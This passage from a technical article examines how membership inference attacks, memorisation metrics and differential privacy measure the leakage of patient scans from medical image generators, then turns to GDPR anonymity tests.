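| Ordinary | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 1 |

A single threshold would flag the ordinary X-ray first because its loss is lower. Judged by the ratio, however, that loss is no evidence either way about whether the generator trained on the X-ray. The loss of the unusual X-ray is 12 times as likely if the generator trained on it as if it did not.

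The best-known version is LiRA, the Likelihood-Ratio Attack. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested it with 256 reference models in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. LiRA's designers built it for classifiers, where it uses the model's confidence in the correct label instead of the loss. Training hundreds of diffusion models takes a lot of compute. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes an approach that needs less, which predicts a separate loss threshold for each image from the image's characteristics.

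### Counting hits at 0.1% false positives

Researchers usually report the AUC of such an attack together with its true-positive rate (sensitivity) at a very low false-positive rate, often 0.1%. Suppose an auditor tests two generators, each with 10,000 training images and 10,000 held-out images, and sets the threshold to flag 10 held-out images. The first generator fits every training image slightly better than if it had not trained on that image. The second has memorised 200 training images so well that they score above all the others, and it fits the other 9,800 no better than held-out images.

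| Generator | AUC | Training images flagged | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight leak for everyone | 0.60 | about 31 | 0.3% |
| Severe leak for 200 images | 0.51 | about 210 | 2.1% |

An attacker could identify 200 of the second generator's training images with hardly any mistakes, even though its AUC is barely distinguishable from chance and makes it look safer than the first. The AUC averages over all pairs of training and held-out images, so a few hundred exposed images have little effect on it.

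Measuring the true-positive rate requires many held-out images, because 0.1% of 1,000 is only one image. The rate also does not give the probability that a flag is correct, which again depends on how common true matches are. For the second generator, 95% of the flags are correct, but only about 18% would be if one candidate in a hundred were a training image.

Jebreel and colleagues found further problems when they tested LiRA on classifiers of photographs, traffic signs and shopping records. An attacker cannot set the threshold using the target model's training data, and thresholds taken from reference models instead did not give the intended false-positive rate. Common precautions against overfitting weakened the attack considerably. The list of flagged records also changed a lot between training runs, although the ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable.

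### Brain MRI and chest X-rays

In *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Tokuoka and colleagues (2025) describe their attack as the first designed for diffusion models trained on medical images. They suspected that the usual scores fail on scans because fine detail is hard to reconstruct in any image, while large dark backgrounds are easy.

The FCRE attack deterministically brings an image to a moderate noise level, then takes one step further and one step back. The generator should return closer to the starting point if it trained on the image. FCRE measures the difference using SSIM and pixel distance, ignoring the smoothest patches of the image and those with the most fine detail.

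Zhao and colleagues trained one generator on 37,000 brain MRI slices from 740 patients and another on about 3,600 chest X-rays. They report the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, ten times the rate in the example above:

| Score | Brain MRI: AUC / training images found | Chest X-ray: AUC / training images found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain denoising loss | 0.428 / 0.1% | 0.390 / 0.3% |
| SecMI, an earlier reconstruction attack | 0.708 / 5.2% | 0.907 / 17.6% |
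| PIA, another earlier attack | 0.825 / 6.1% | 0.601 / 0.0% |
| FCRE | 0.926 / 32.8% | 0.971 / 40.9% |

An auditor who used only the plain loss would have found no leak in either generator, but FCRE found about 41% of the training X-rays for one of them. This illustrates the warning in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) that a negative result does not prove an image was absent from training.

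The plain loss did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.39. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weakness of existing scores to differences in difficulty between images. But they divided the X-rays at random, so difficult images should be equally common in both groups. Difficulty could pull the AUC towards 0.5 but should not push it down to 0.39, and with 3,600 images in each group, chance does not explain a gap that large. They do not explain the below-chance result, so the plain-loss results are a doubtful baseline for judging how much FCRE improves performance.

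The strong MRI result has a different weakness, because the training scans came from 16 institutions and the held-out scans came from another one. A score could separate the two groups by differences in scanners or image preparation, without detecting whether a scan was used in training. The X-ray comparison avoids this problem because both groups come from the same collection.

However, the X-ray generator trained for so long that it processed each X-ray about 5,300 times (300,000 steps of 64 images). Dar and colleagues' generator had copied more than half of its 5,000 training X-rays after 3,000 passes. The 41% therefore probably comes from a generator that had memorised heavily, although Zhao and colleagues present the training length as a compromise that avoids overfitting. FCRE could find much less after shorter training on more images.

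### The discriminator of a GAN

A GAN has no denoising loss, but the output of its discriminator, the network that classifies images as real or generated, can be used instead. The discriminator is trained on the same images many times and can become overconfident that they are real. In *Tunable Privacy Risk Evaluation of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kaabachi, Briki and colleagues (2024) use the score 1 − D(z), where D(z) is the discriminator's output for an image z, and flag images with a low score. For a false-positive rate of 1%, they set the threshold so that 1% of a reference set of other people's images score below it.

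They trained GANs on small X-rays and retinal scans, with four random seeds for each dataset. The table shows the best values they found across different thresholds:

| Data | Balanced accuracy | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.896 | 96.2% |
| Retinal scans | 0.831 | 87.3% |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 0.740 | 79.1% |

For chest X-rays, balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.17 across seeds. Because balanced accuracy cannot exceed 1, at least one of the four GANs must have leaked much less than the others. A hospital that tests one GAN and releases another trained in the same way may therefore misjudge how much the released GAN leaks.

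Hospitals can usually withhold the discriminator, because recipients need only the generator to produce images. Kaabachi and colleagues acknowledge that this is common. A hospital that does so can still use their score for its own testing, but the score doesn't measure what an outsider could do.

### Raising the noise until the patient disappears

Unlike membership scores, the planted marks that Dombrowski and Kainz call *synthetic anatomical fingerprints* can show what a generator does with what it has learned about a patient. After training on a marked X-ray, the generator may forget the mark, copy it together with the original patient, or generalise by drawing the mark in other bodies.

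Dombrowski and Kainz tell these outcomes apart by training one classifier to detect the mark and another to recognise the marked patient. They hide the marked area when training the patient classifier so that it must rely on the rest of the image. They count a synthetic image as a copy only if both classifiers give a positive result.

The marks were a grey disk, a patch from another X-ray showing a medical device, and patches from patients of the opposite sex, with the patches blended in so that their edges hardly showed. The type of mark made little difference. None of the three reappeared in synthetic chest X-rays, while a generator trained on a small set of eye photographs copied all three together with the original image. Generalisation was rare. In chest X-rays, it began when about three training images carried the same mark, but even when nine did, only one of 50,000 synthetic images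 showed it.

Counting copies works for small training sets, but a generator trained on tens of thousands of images might need an impractical number of samples to produce even one. Dombrowski and Kainz therefore use an indicator called t′, which starts from the private image:

1. Add noise to the image up to level t.
2. Let the generator remove the noise, and repeat this 16 times with different noise.
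3. Check with the classifiers whether the results still show the patient and the mark.
4. Raise t until they no longer do. The level at which the generator starts to produce a different image is t′.

The score t′ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (pure noise), and a high value means that the generator recovers the patient's image from very little information. t′ is closely related to the denoising loss, which measures how well the generator restores an image at a given noise level.

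The reasoning behind t′ starts with the probability of producing any image close enough to the private image x_p to expose the patient. If Ω_p is the set of all such images and p_s is the generator's output distribution, this probability is

q(p) = ∫ over Ω_p of p_s(x) dx

Dombrowski and Kainz approximate the integral by following x_p through rising noise levels up to t′, and derive an upper bound that depends on t′ and on the likelihood of the images along the way. They report only t′, as a measure of how far the dangerous region extends. t′ is not a probability, and two generators with the same t′ could have very different chances of producing a copy.

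They first tested it on generators of tiny images, 28 pixels wide, and drew 50,000 samples from each:

| Training data | Training images | Copies expected from random copying | Copies found | t′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 546 | 91.6 | 57 | 0.886 |
| Retinal photographs | 1,080 | 46.3 | 52 | 0.998 |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 4,708 | 10.6 | 2 | 0.718 |
| Blood cells | 11,959 | 4.2 | 0 | 0.241 |
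| Abdominal CT | 13,940 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.582 |
| Chest X-rays | 78,468 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.206 |

The three generators that produced copies have the three highest values. The pattern is weaker for full-size chest X-rays. The generator trained on 875 images produced 47 copies and had a t′ of 0.75, while the one trained on 1,750 produced only 5 copies but had a t′ of 0.86. The one trained on 28,007 images produced no copies but still had a t′ of 0.60.

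Dombrowski and Kainz interpret such cases as a *capacity* for memorisation that ordinary sampling may never reach. This is possible, but their tables give t′ only for training images. A little noise leaves most of an X-ray intact, so any competent generator should also restore a held-out X-ray, giving it a t′ above zero. The t′ of about 0.60 for the largest training set would not be evidence of memorisation if held-out X-rays had a similar value. An auditor could check this by training a patient classifier for some held-out patients and computing t′ for them.

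The value of t′ also depends on the experiment, and for chest X-rays it was only 0.14 to 0.43 in the tests of different marks. A patient classifier that confuses similar patients also makes t′ too high. Dombrowski and Kainz warn that a low t′ does not rule out memorisation. The metric is best suited to comparing similar generators using the same classifiers. In one such comparison, shrinking the network from 114 million parameters to 28 million lowered t′ from 0.77 to 0.64 and the number of copies from 5 to 0. But the small networks had simply lost rare features, and their images were worse.

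### Rare prompts as keys

Ordinary sampling may miss a memorised image that the right prompt retrieves easily. To measure how unusual a prompt is, Dombrowski and Kainz use *surprisal*. For a disease label c that accompanies a share p(c) of the training images, it is

I(c) = −log₂ p(c)

The rarest label in their experiment applied to 114 of 38,493 X-rays, which gives 8.4 bits. The most common applied to roughly 13,000, which gives about 1.5 bits. They made similar estimates for the words in a report, the outline of the lungs, and a list of features computed from an image. They trained generators to accept each of these as a prompt, then put the same mark in 20 X-rays with either very unusual or very ordinary prompts. Perfect copying would have produced about 200 marked images in each case.

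| Type of prompt | Unusual prompts: images with the mark / with mark and patient | Ordinary prompts: images with the mark / with mark and patient |
|---|---|---|
| Disease label | 38 / 22 | 1 / 1 |
| Report text | 195 / 180 | 0 / 0 |
| Image features | 57 / 57 | 21 / 15 |
| Lung outline | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

An unusual prompt matches few training images, so the generator has little else to draw on. Of the images made from unusual disease labels, the 16 that showed the mark without the patient come closest to generalisation, but they were blurry. The generator failed to produce proper images from unusual lung outlines, so the zeros for those prompts are not reassuring.

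One ordinary report text appeared 50 times in the training data, 20 of them with an image that carried the same mark, but none of 500 images generated from that text showed the mark. Dombrowski and Kainz suggest that the generator splits the text into common words and does not connect the mark with the text as a whole.

Rarity may not explain every case, because the de-identification markers that Dutt linked to memorisation in MIMIC-CXR presumably occur in many reports. They may matter because they tend to appear in long, specific reports, but neither study tests this.

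Dombrowski and Kainz recommend avoiding names and unique phrases in prompts and using common labels or outlines instead. Their generators also differed in design, so prompt type may not fully explain the differences in the table. The large gap between unusual and ordinary report texts is still a good reason for auditors to test the rarest prompts separately, since a random sample would contain few of them.

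### Patients hidden in the average

Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured how unevenly the risk of membership inference falls on patients (*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, *Nature*, 2026). They attacked diagnostic and predictive models, not image generators. Their seven datasets included chest X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs, heart recordings and emergency department records.

For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of the other 100. For each record x, they compared the confidence that the two groups of models gave to the correct diagnosis, after converting it to log-odds. If μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for models trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ those for the others, the AUC for that one record is

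AUC(x) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both standard deviations are equal and the means are one standard deviation apart, the AUC is 0.76. To reach 0.95, which Knolle and colleagues call near-perfect, the means must be 2.3 standard deviations apart. A patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, because identifying one record is enough to show that the patient took part.

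Across all records, the attacks did little better than guessing, but every dataset contained a small group of highly exposed patients. Both can be true because if one patient in a thousand were perfectly exposed and the rest not at all, the overall AUC would still be about 0.5005.

These scores are too high to result only from taking the highest of many noisy scores, though doing so can create the appearance of risk. With 100 models in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04, so if there were no leak, the highest AUC among the 360,159 mammograms would be only about 0.7.

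The number of exposed patients depended heavily on the model. For skin photographs, the share with an AUC of at least 0.95 was:

| Model | Image width | Near-perfect attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 pixels | none |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 pixels | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same vision transformer | 128 pixels | 1 in 10 |

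The largest jump, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, came from giving the same type of network larger images, although Knolle and colleagues present the overall increase as an effect of model capacity. Image size matters because most of their tests used 64-pixel images, while hospitals use much more detailed ones. The skin collection has no patient identifiers, so these shares are of images, not people.

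Unusual patients were at greater risk. Among the 1% of mammograms most exposed to the attack, those with findings suspicious of cancer were about 13 times as common as in the whole dataset, although the models were trained only to predict breast density. In the emergency department data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset.

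Knolle and colleagues argue that even the true-positive rate at very low false-positive rates is not enough, because researchers still calculate it across all records. In the earlier example with 200 exposed images, researchers could use the rate to detect a serious leak, but not to identify whose images are at risk. They can identify those patients by repeating the attack on many models, which also helps with the unstable lists that Jebreel and colleagues found when they compared single runs.

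They also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, using a single existing model as a reference, and reached overall AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. This attack can run on an ordinary computer. But the training and held-out images came from different hospitals, as in Zhao and colleagues' MRI test. A model might also be more confident about new X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training images, so the AUCs could partly reflect differences between the hospitals.

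The attacker may not need the exact scan used in training. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), a follow-up study, found that a patient's past records also shift a model's predictions for that patient's future records, including some in which the patient's health has changed. The study focuses mainly on misdiagnosis, but the same shift might let an attacker test for membership with a later scan.

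Knolle and colleagues expect their method to work on generators with little change, though it would take a lot of computation. Their whole study took about 900 hours on one graphics processor. Dombrowski and Kainz needed about 11 hours to train each generator of 28-pixel images, so training 200 would take 2,200 hours for a single dataset. Knolle told Physics World, in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, that he plans to study generators next. Until someone does, the study's shares of exposed patients should not be applied to synthetic images. The difference between average and individual risk is still a reason to distrust a low average for a generator, particularly since rare prompts make copying more likely.

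### Who can compute the loss

To compute a denoising loss, an attacker must feed a noisy version of a real scan into the generator and read its prediction. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes access to such intermediate results as the field's usual assumption. The assumption is realistic if a hospital shares the generator itself, the "model as a dataset" that Khosravi and colleagues describe. A recipient could then test any scan they hold, as often as they like.

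If the hospital releases only synthetic images, outsiders cannot compute the loss, t′ or the discriminator's output. They can still attempt membership inference by comparing a scan with the released images, but they have less information, so their result could be far below FCRE's 41%. *Classifier-Derived Guidance for Diffusion-Based Medical Dataset Distillation* therefore recommends assessing access to images separately from access to model parameters.

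Anyone with the generator can produce images like those released, so the best possible attack on the generator is at least as good as the best attack on the images alone. If the best possible attack on the generator failed, the released images would also be safe from membership inference. But a known attack can fail where a better one would succeed, as happened with the plain loss on the chest X-rays, so a hospital that releases images should also test the images themselves.

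## Divergence measures and differential privacy

A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Most studies of synthetic images report one because researchers judge a generator's realism by how closely its images, as a group, resemble real scans. A generator that copied every patient's scans could still score well. Differential privacy also relies on a divergence, but between the distributions of training results with and without one record. Keeping this divergence small limits what anyone can learn about that record.

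### Why copying gives a perfect score

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between a real distribution P and a synthetic distribution Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ over x of P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If a generator picks at random from a training set of four scans, P(x) and Q(x) are both 1/4 for every scan, so every logarithm is zero. The divergence is then zero, the best possible value, even though the generator leaks every scan. A generator that leaks nothing because it only invents new patients gives the four scans a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite, the worst possible value.

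The copying generator would score very badly against the whole patient population, because it gives zero probability to scans from anyone outside the training set. But nobody knows the true distribution of all possible scans. Most generators also cannot compute the exact probability of an image, as Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues (2023) point out in *Feature Likelihood Divergence*.

Researchers therefore usually report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which needs only samples. A network turns each image into an embedding, and the FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the real and synthetic embeddings:

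FID = ‖μ_real − μ_syn‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_syn − 2(Σ_real Σ_syn)^½)

If each embedding were a single number, this would reduce to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the four training scans have the embeddings 2, 4, 6 and 8:

| Generator | Embeddings of its images | FID against the training scans |
|---|---|---|
| Redraws the training scans | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 |
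| Invents realistic new patients | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 |
| Copies one patient every time | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 14 |
| Produces only static | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 21 |

A poor FID is not evidence of privacy, because a generator that completely exposes one patient can also have a poor FID. Small changes to the images can also worsen the score. When Jiralerspong and colleagues applied barely visible blur and compression to the output of a leading photograph generator, its FID became worse than that of weaker generators. A hospital that released lightly compressed copies of its patients' scans would similarly get a worse FID without protecting those patients.

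Computing the FID against held-out images does not solve the problem. In the same study, a "copycat" that redrew training photographs had a better held-out FID than the best real generators. This is because the FID compares only means and covariances, which are almost the same for a large training set and for new images from the same source.

*On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) analysed over 11,000 submissions to a competition for image generators and found that memorisation was highly correlated with scores on FID and another popular quality measure. For medical images, *Metrics that matter* (2025) replaced part of a synthetic set with training images and found that the FID improved as the share of training images grew. A segmentation network trained on the contaminated sets performed about as well as before, so a test of usefulness would not have revealed the leak.

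### Are synthetic images closer than held-out ones?

One fix is to compute the FID twice, once against training images and once against held-out images, and compare the scores. Regina and colleagues did this for their CT slices and added the distance between the real training and held-out slices as a baseline. But when Jiralerspong and colleagues planted copies among synthetic photographs, the gap between the scores was small and did not grow steadily with the number of copies.

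Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, compare individual distances instead:

1. For each of m synthetic and n held-out images, find the distance to the nearest training image.
2. Over all pairs of one synthetic and one held-out image, compute the share Δ in which the synthetic image is farther away. Without copying, it should be about one half.
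3. Convert Δ into a z-score, z = (Δ − ½) / √[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)].
4. Divide the images into clusters of similar images, repeat the test in each cluster, and average the z-scores, weighting each by the cluster's share of held-out images.

The average is called C_T. A clearly negative value means that the synthetic images are suspiciously close to the training set, and a positive value means that they are farther from it than real images usually are. The test compares both synthetic and real images with the same training set, so it avoids the mismatch in pool sizes that inflated the copy counts of earlier filters.

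Meehan and colleagues tested C_T on a simple generator that they could gradually push towards pure copying. C_T fell sharply, while the FID hardly changed. But C_T measures the strength of the evidence for copying across the whole set, so a few copies barely affect it. If 20 of 1,000 synthetic scans are exact copies and the other 980 behave like held-out scans, Δ is 0.49. With 1,000 held-out scans, z is −0.8, well within the range of chance.

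Poor images can also hide copies. If 200 of the 1,000 scans are copies and the others are farther from the training set than a held-out scan 62.5% of the time, Δ is exactly one half. The clusters are meant to prevent this, but they help only if copies and poor images fall into different clusters. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) notes that the test is guaranteed to work only when copying shows up across the whole dataset. Regina and colleagues found a flaw that could hide copies in this way. The black corners of their generated CT slices contained about 20 times as much noise as those of real slices, and an early version of one of their networks rejected every generated slice because of it. An embedding sensitive to such noise would place even exact copies of the anatomy far from the training set.

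C_T can also raise a false alarm when a generator produces only typical-looking patients. Its images tend to be closer to the training images than held-out images are, because the held-out group includes unusual patients. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared such measures on 41 sets of generated photographs and concluded that none could separate memorisation from problems such as a loss of variety.

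An average distance can miss a few copied images. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of a method for fine-tuning medical image generators, compared the average distance from synthetic images to their nearest training images with the average distance to their nearest test images. The averages differed by less than 0.012, and the study concluded that there was no memorisation specific to the training set. But a separate check with the image fingerprint pHash flagged two of its synthetic chest X-rays as near-duplicates of training images. These matches may be false, but two real copies would barely have changed the average.

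### Authenticity and identifiability

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, judge each synthetic image separately. They find its nearest training image, x*, and call the synthetic image *authentic* if

distance(synthetic image, x*) > distance(x*, nearest other training image)

The authenticity score is the share of synthetic images that pass the authenticity test. In a competition for generating intensive care records, the winning entry had only added random noise to real patients' data, and its authenticity was among the lowest of the 16 entries. In *Metrics that matter*, authenticity fell as training images leaked into the synthetic medical images, while the FID improved.

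The score is harder to read as a measure of risk. A newly invented image can often fail the test even when the training set is large, although Alaa and colleagues assume it almost never will. If images are scattered at random along a line, the gap between two neighbouring images is shorter than the gaps on either side of it a third of the time. Each such gap joins two images that are each other's nearest neighbour, so two thirds of all images belong to such a pair, however many images there are. A perfect generator's new image would be just another point on the line, so it would fail the test two thirds of the time.

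The failure rate is different for embeddings with many dimensions. Jiralerspong and colleagues tested photograph generators and found authenticity scores between 66% and 93%. An auditor could find the right baseline by computing the authenticity of held-out images. Without that baseline, there is little support for Alaa and colleagues' interpretation that a score of 0.4 for synthetic COVID-19 records means 60% of patients may have personal information exposed. The score also counts synthetic records rather than patients, and several records may resemble the same patient.

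Duplicate images cause the opposite error. Regina and colleagues found 69 exact duplicates among the 10,000 CT slices in the ImageCLEF training data. A duplicated slice is at distance zero from its nearest other training image, so a synthetic copy with even the slightest noise passes as authentic. Adjacent slices from the same patient cause a milder form of this error. A generator is also most likely to memorise duplicated images.

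Yoon and colleagues, who designed a GAN for patient records called ADS-GAN, instead check each training record and count it as identifiable if the nearest synthetic record is closer to it than any other training record is. A synthetic dataset is *ε-identifiable* if the share of identifiable training records is below ε. This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy. Alaa and colleagues tested ADS-GAN on the COVID-19 records and found that giving more weight to its privacy term raised authenticity but made the synthetic records less realistic.

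This measure needs a baseline as well. Suppose a perfect generator produces as many records as there are in the training set. For any training record, the nearest other record is equally likely to be real or synthetic, so about half of the training records count as identifiable even though the generator has copied nobody. With ten synthetic records per training record, the share is 10/11, or 91%. A hospital that required an ε of 0.05 would reject every perfect generator unless it released very few images. *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models*, a survey by Padariya, Taherkhani and colleagues (2025), lists Yoon and colleagues' work under re-identification, but the measure uses no outside information and links no record to a name.

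### Feature Likelihood Divergence

Jiralerspong and colleagues proposed a score that comes closer to the comparison with the whole population that KL divergence would ideally make. The Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) works as follows:

1. Turn all images into embeddings.
2. Place a bell-shaped probability curve (a Gaussian) around each synthetic image.
3. Adjust the width of each curve so that together they give the training images the highest possible probability.
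4. Measure how much probability the curves give to held-out images.

If a synthetic image is a copy, the best width for its curve is close to zero. The curve becomes a spike that covers the copied training image and practically nothing else, so held-out images get a low probability and the score gets worse. With d dimensions in the embedding and a constant C that makes the score of an ideal generator zero,

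FLD = −(100/d) · log p(held-out images) − C

A lower FLD is better. Jiralerspong and colleagues also compute the FLD with training images in place of held-out ones in the last step. If the training value is lower, the generator fits its training images better than new ones. They tested the gap between the two values by gradually replacing synthetic photographs with altered copies of training photographs. The gap was the only measure that consistently detected the copies under every alteration, although the effect was weaker for large alterations. C_T missed the copies with the largest alterations and detected the others only when there were many of them.

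The FLD itself is a poor privacy score because it penalises blurry or repetitive images more than copied ones, unless nearly all the images are copies. Among generators trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the one with the best FLD also had the gap that most strongly indicated overfitting, and the same was true for the larger ImageNet collection. An auditor concerned with privacy should therefore look at the gap. C_T was positive for all these generators, although Jiralerspong and colleagues found near-copies in the output of every CIFAR10 generator whose images they ranked by likely copying. They tested the FLD only on photographs, so its sensitivity to copied scans is unknown.

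### Training with and without one record

Differential privacy does not look for copies. It requires the training procedure to behave almost the same whether or not any one record is in the data. Let M be the procedure, including its random choices, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. As Kossen, Hirzel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toward Sharing Brain Images*, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

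Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The output can be the generator itself. A small ε means strong protection, and δ allows for a small probability that the protection fails.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the outputs that would make an attacker conclude that the record was used in training. The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

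true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

This holds for every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and even if the attacker knows all the other records. How much it rules out depends heavily on ε. With δ = 0.00001, the limits are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | At 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
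| 3 | 20 | 2.0% | 20% |
| 5.64 | 281 | 28% | no limit |
| 7.4 | 1,636 | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means that the formula gives more than 100%. Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives another limit, but with an ε of 5.64 and a 1% false-positive rate, it still allows a true-positive rate of 99.6%. These limits apply to the best possible attack, and real attacks may have much lower true-positive rates.

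An ε that is nearly useless against membership inference can still make near-copies of a patient's scan very unlikely, provided that the guarantee covers everything in the training data that came from that patient. Suppose the chance of releasing a near-copy would be one in a million without the patient's data. With the data and an ε of 5.64, the chance is at most 281 in a million (about 0.03%) plus δ.

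### Keeping account of the noise

A generator usually gets this guarantee by being trained with differentially private stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the procedure computes how each record in a small batch would change the network, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total, so that no single record can have a large effect. In a GAN, only the discriminator receives real images, so Kossen and colleagues added the noise to the discriminator's training.

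Each step reveals a little more, and simply adding up the ε of thousands of steps would greatly overstate the total. Rényi differential privacy keeps a tighter account, using a divergence with an adjustable order α > 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_Q[(P(x)/Q(x))^α]

P and Q are now the output distributions of training with and without one record, and E_Q is an average over outputs drawn from Q. As the order α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to rare outputs that would strongly reveal the record. A training procedure is (α, ε)-Rényi differentially private if the divergence of order α is at most ε for every pair of datasets that differ in one record.

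At a fixed α, the costs of the steps add up. A total Rényi cost of ε_R then converts to ordinary differential privacy with

ε = ε_R + log[(α − 1)/α] − (log δ + log α)/(α − 1)

For example, if α is 10 and each of 10,000 steps adds 0.0004, the total is 4. With δ = 0.00001, this converts to an ε of about 4.9.

Anything a recipient computes from the trained generator has the same differential privacy guarantee as the generator, as long as the computation does not use the patients' data again. A hospital can therefore release the generator and let recipients make as many images as they like.

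Filtering the output against the training set breaks this condition. Four of the ImageCLEF entries that Andrei and colleagues describe as differentially private used filters that compared candidates with real training slices. The networks in these filters were trained on the same slices without differential privacy. Even if the generator had been trained privately, the guarantee would not cover the filtered images. The same applies to any filter that rejects images for resembling a patient's scan, because the choice of what to release then depends on that scan.

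### A slice is not a patient

Differential privacy protects a single record, which may not correspond to a single person. Andrei and colleagues report an ε of 5.64 for the ImageCLEF entries but do not specify what counts as a record. They had no patient identifiers, so they could not have grouped the slices by patient. If the guarantee holds, which their own account leaves in doubt, it could therefore apply only to single slices.

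A guarantee of ε for changing one record implies a guarantee of kε for changing k records. The average ImageCLEF patient has about 67 slices, so the ε per patient is 67 × 5.64, or about 378. The factor e^378 has 165 digits, and δ also grows enormously, so the guarantee provides no useful limit. To get an ε of 5.64 per patient this way, the team would have needed an ε of about 0.08 per slice.

This calculation gives only the limit per patient that follows from the guarantee for single slices. The real leakage per patient could be much smaller, and a direct analysis at patient level might give a better limit. But the earlier argument about near-copies also fails here. Removing one slice leaves its neighbours in the training set, and a generator could closely reproduce the missing slice by copying them. A near-copy would then be likely even without the slice, and 281 times its probability would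 exceed 1, so the guarantee would not rule out a near-copy.

Kossen and colleagues' study has the same problem on a larger scale. They cut 1,000 small patches from the brain scans of each of 41 patients and set δ to 1 divided by the total number of patches, 41,000. Their ε therefore applies to a single patch, although they describe differential privacy as limiting the leakage for every individual. Their best private generator had an ε of 7.4, which becomes 7,400 for a patient's 1,000 patches.

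### What the noise costs

Kossen and colleagues generated patches of brain MR angiographies, together with outlines of the vessels. They then trained a segmentation network on the patches and tested it on real patients. The Dice score measures how well the network's outlines overlap with the true ones, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match:

| Training data for the segmentation network | Dice, test patients from the same study | Dice, patients from a second study |
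|---|---|---|
| Real patches | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic patches, no differential privacy | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Synthetic patches, ε = 7.4 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The network trained on private patches still found the large vessels reasonably well but made many mistakes on small ones. Below an ε of 5, the results became unstable and the Dice score fell below 0.61. At an ε of 1.3, the images were almost pure noise. The privacy guarantee of ε = 7.4 covers only a single training run, but the researchers trained several generators and picked the best.

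The FID against the training images rose from 62 without differential privacy to 244 at an ε of 5.7. Some of this rise may reflect less copying rather than lower quality, since copying training images lowers the FID. Kossen and colleagues report that the FID against test images varied little with ε. The Dice scores are better evidence of lost quality because they come from patients whose images were not used to train the generator.

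These results date from 2022 and come from a simple GAN and only 41 patients, and newer generators may lose less. A hospital could also train a generator on public images first and use its own patients' images only for the final, private stage.

There is still a good case for differential privacy. Similarity scores can miss leaks that their designers did not anticipate, while a per-patient guarantee would also cover unusual patients and future attacks. Even weak guarantees may help in practice. At an ε of 10.2, the gap between Kossen and colleagues' training and test FIDs was half as large as without differential privacy, which suggests less memorisation.

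The argument against relying on differential privacy is that it often guarantees very little at the values of ε that leave images usable. Kossen and colleagues cite studies that consider an ε below 10 acceptable, but note that there is no consensus. At an ε of 10, the formula sets no limit on attackers who accept a false-positive rate of 0.005% or more. A hospital that uses such a value is therefore relying on the noise to defeat attacks in practice, which it would have to test. Kossen and colleagues did not attack their generators and leave this to future work.

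Protecting whole patients would also reduce image quality more than protecting slices or patches, because the noise has to mask everything that one patient contributes. In a training set of 41 patients, only 40 others provide data that helps mask that contribution.

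## From a score to a legal claim of anonymity

A hospital that calls its synthetic scans anonymous is making a legal claim. In the EU, anonymous data fall outside the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so recipients can reuse and share them freely. Whether data are anonymous depends on what particular people could do with them, and a similarity score does not measure that.

### The legal tests

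Recital 26 of the GDPR treats data as anonymous if nobody can identify a person from them using the "means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains how to apply this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). The likelihood of identification must be "insignificant" but need not be zero. A person counts as identified, even without a name, if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently.

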